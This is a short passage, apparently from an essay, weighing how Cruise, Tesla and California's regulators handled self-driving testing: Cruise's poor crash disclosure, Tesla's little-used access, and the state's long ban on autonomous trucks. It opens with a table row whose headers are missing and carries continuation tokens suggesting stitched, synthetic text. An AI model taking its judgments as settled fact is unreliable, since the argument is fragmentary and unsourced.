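| Reporting in return for access | In detail only after a federal order | No: it called the proposed duties too burdensome | No, but the rules that replaced the ban offer this exchange |

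Cruise did use the crash data to change its cars, so it meets the test most closely related to the premise about motives. Its worst failure was in disclosure. A regulator could reasonably have expected Cruise's engineers to learn from more driving and still have refused to allow it until the company's reports were reliable.

Tesla's results are weak evidence about its engineers, who may be learning a great deal from customers' cars and Austin. But the results undermine the claim that California is preventing Tesla from learning, since the company has hardly used the access it already has.

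California's truck ban was at least as bad as either company's conduct. The state could have allowed a few trucks with safety drivers years earlier and collected reports on them, at little risk to the public. The ban may have begun as ordinary caution about heavy vehicles, but it lasted long after other states had shown that supervised trials were practical, and it didn't require California to review the results of those trials.
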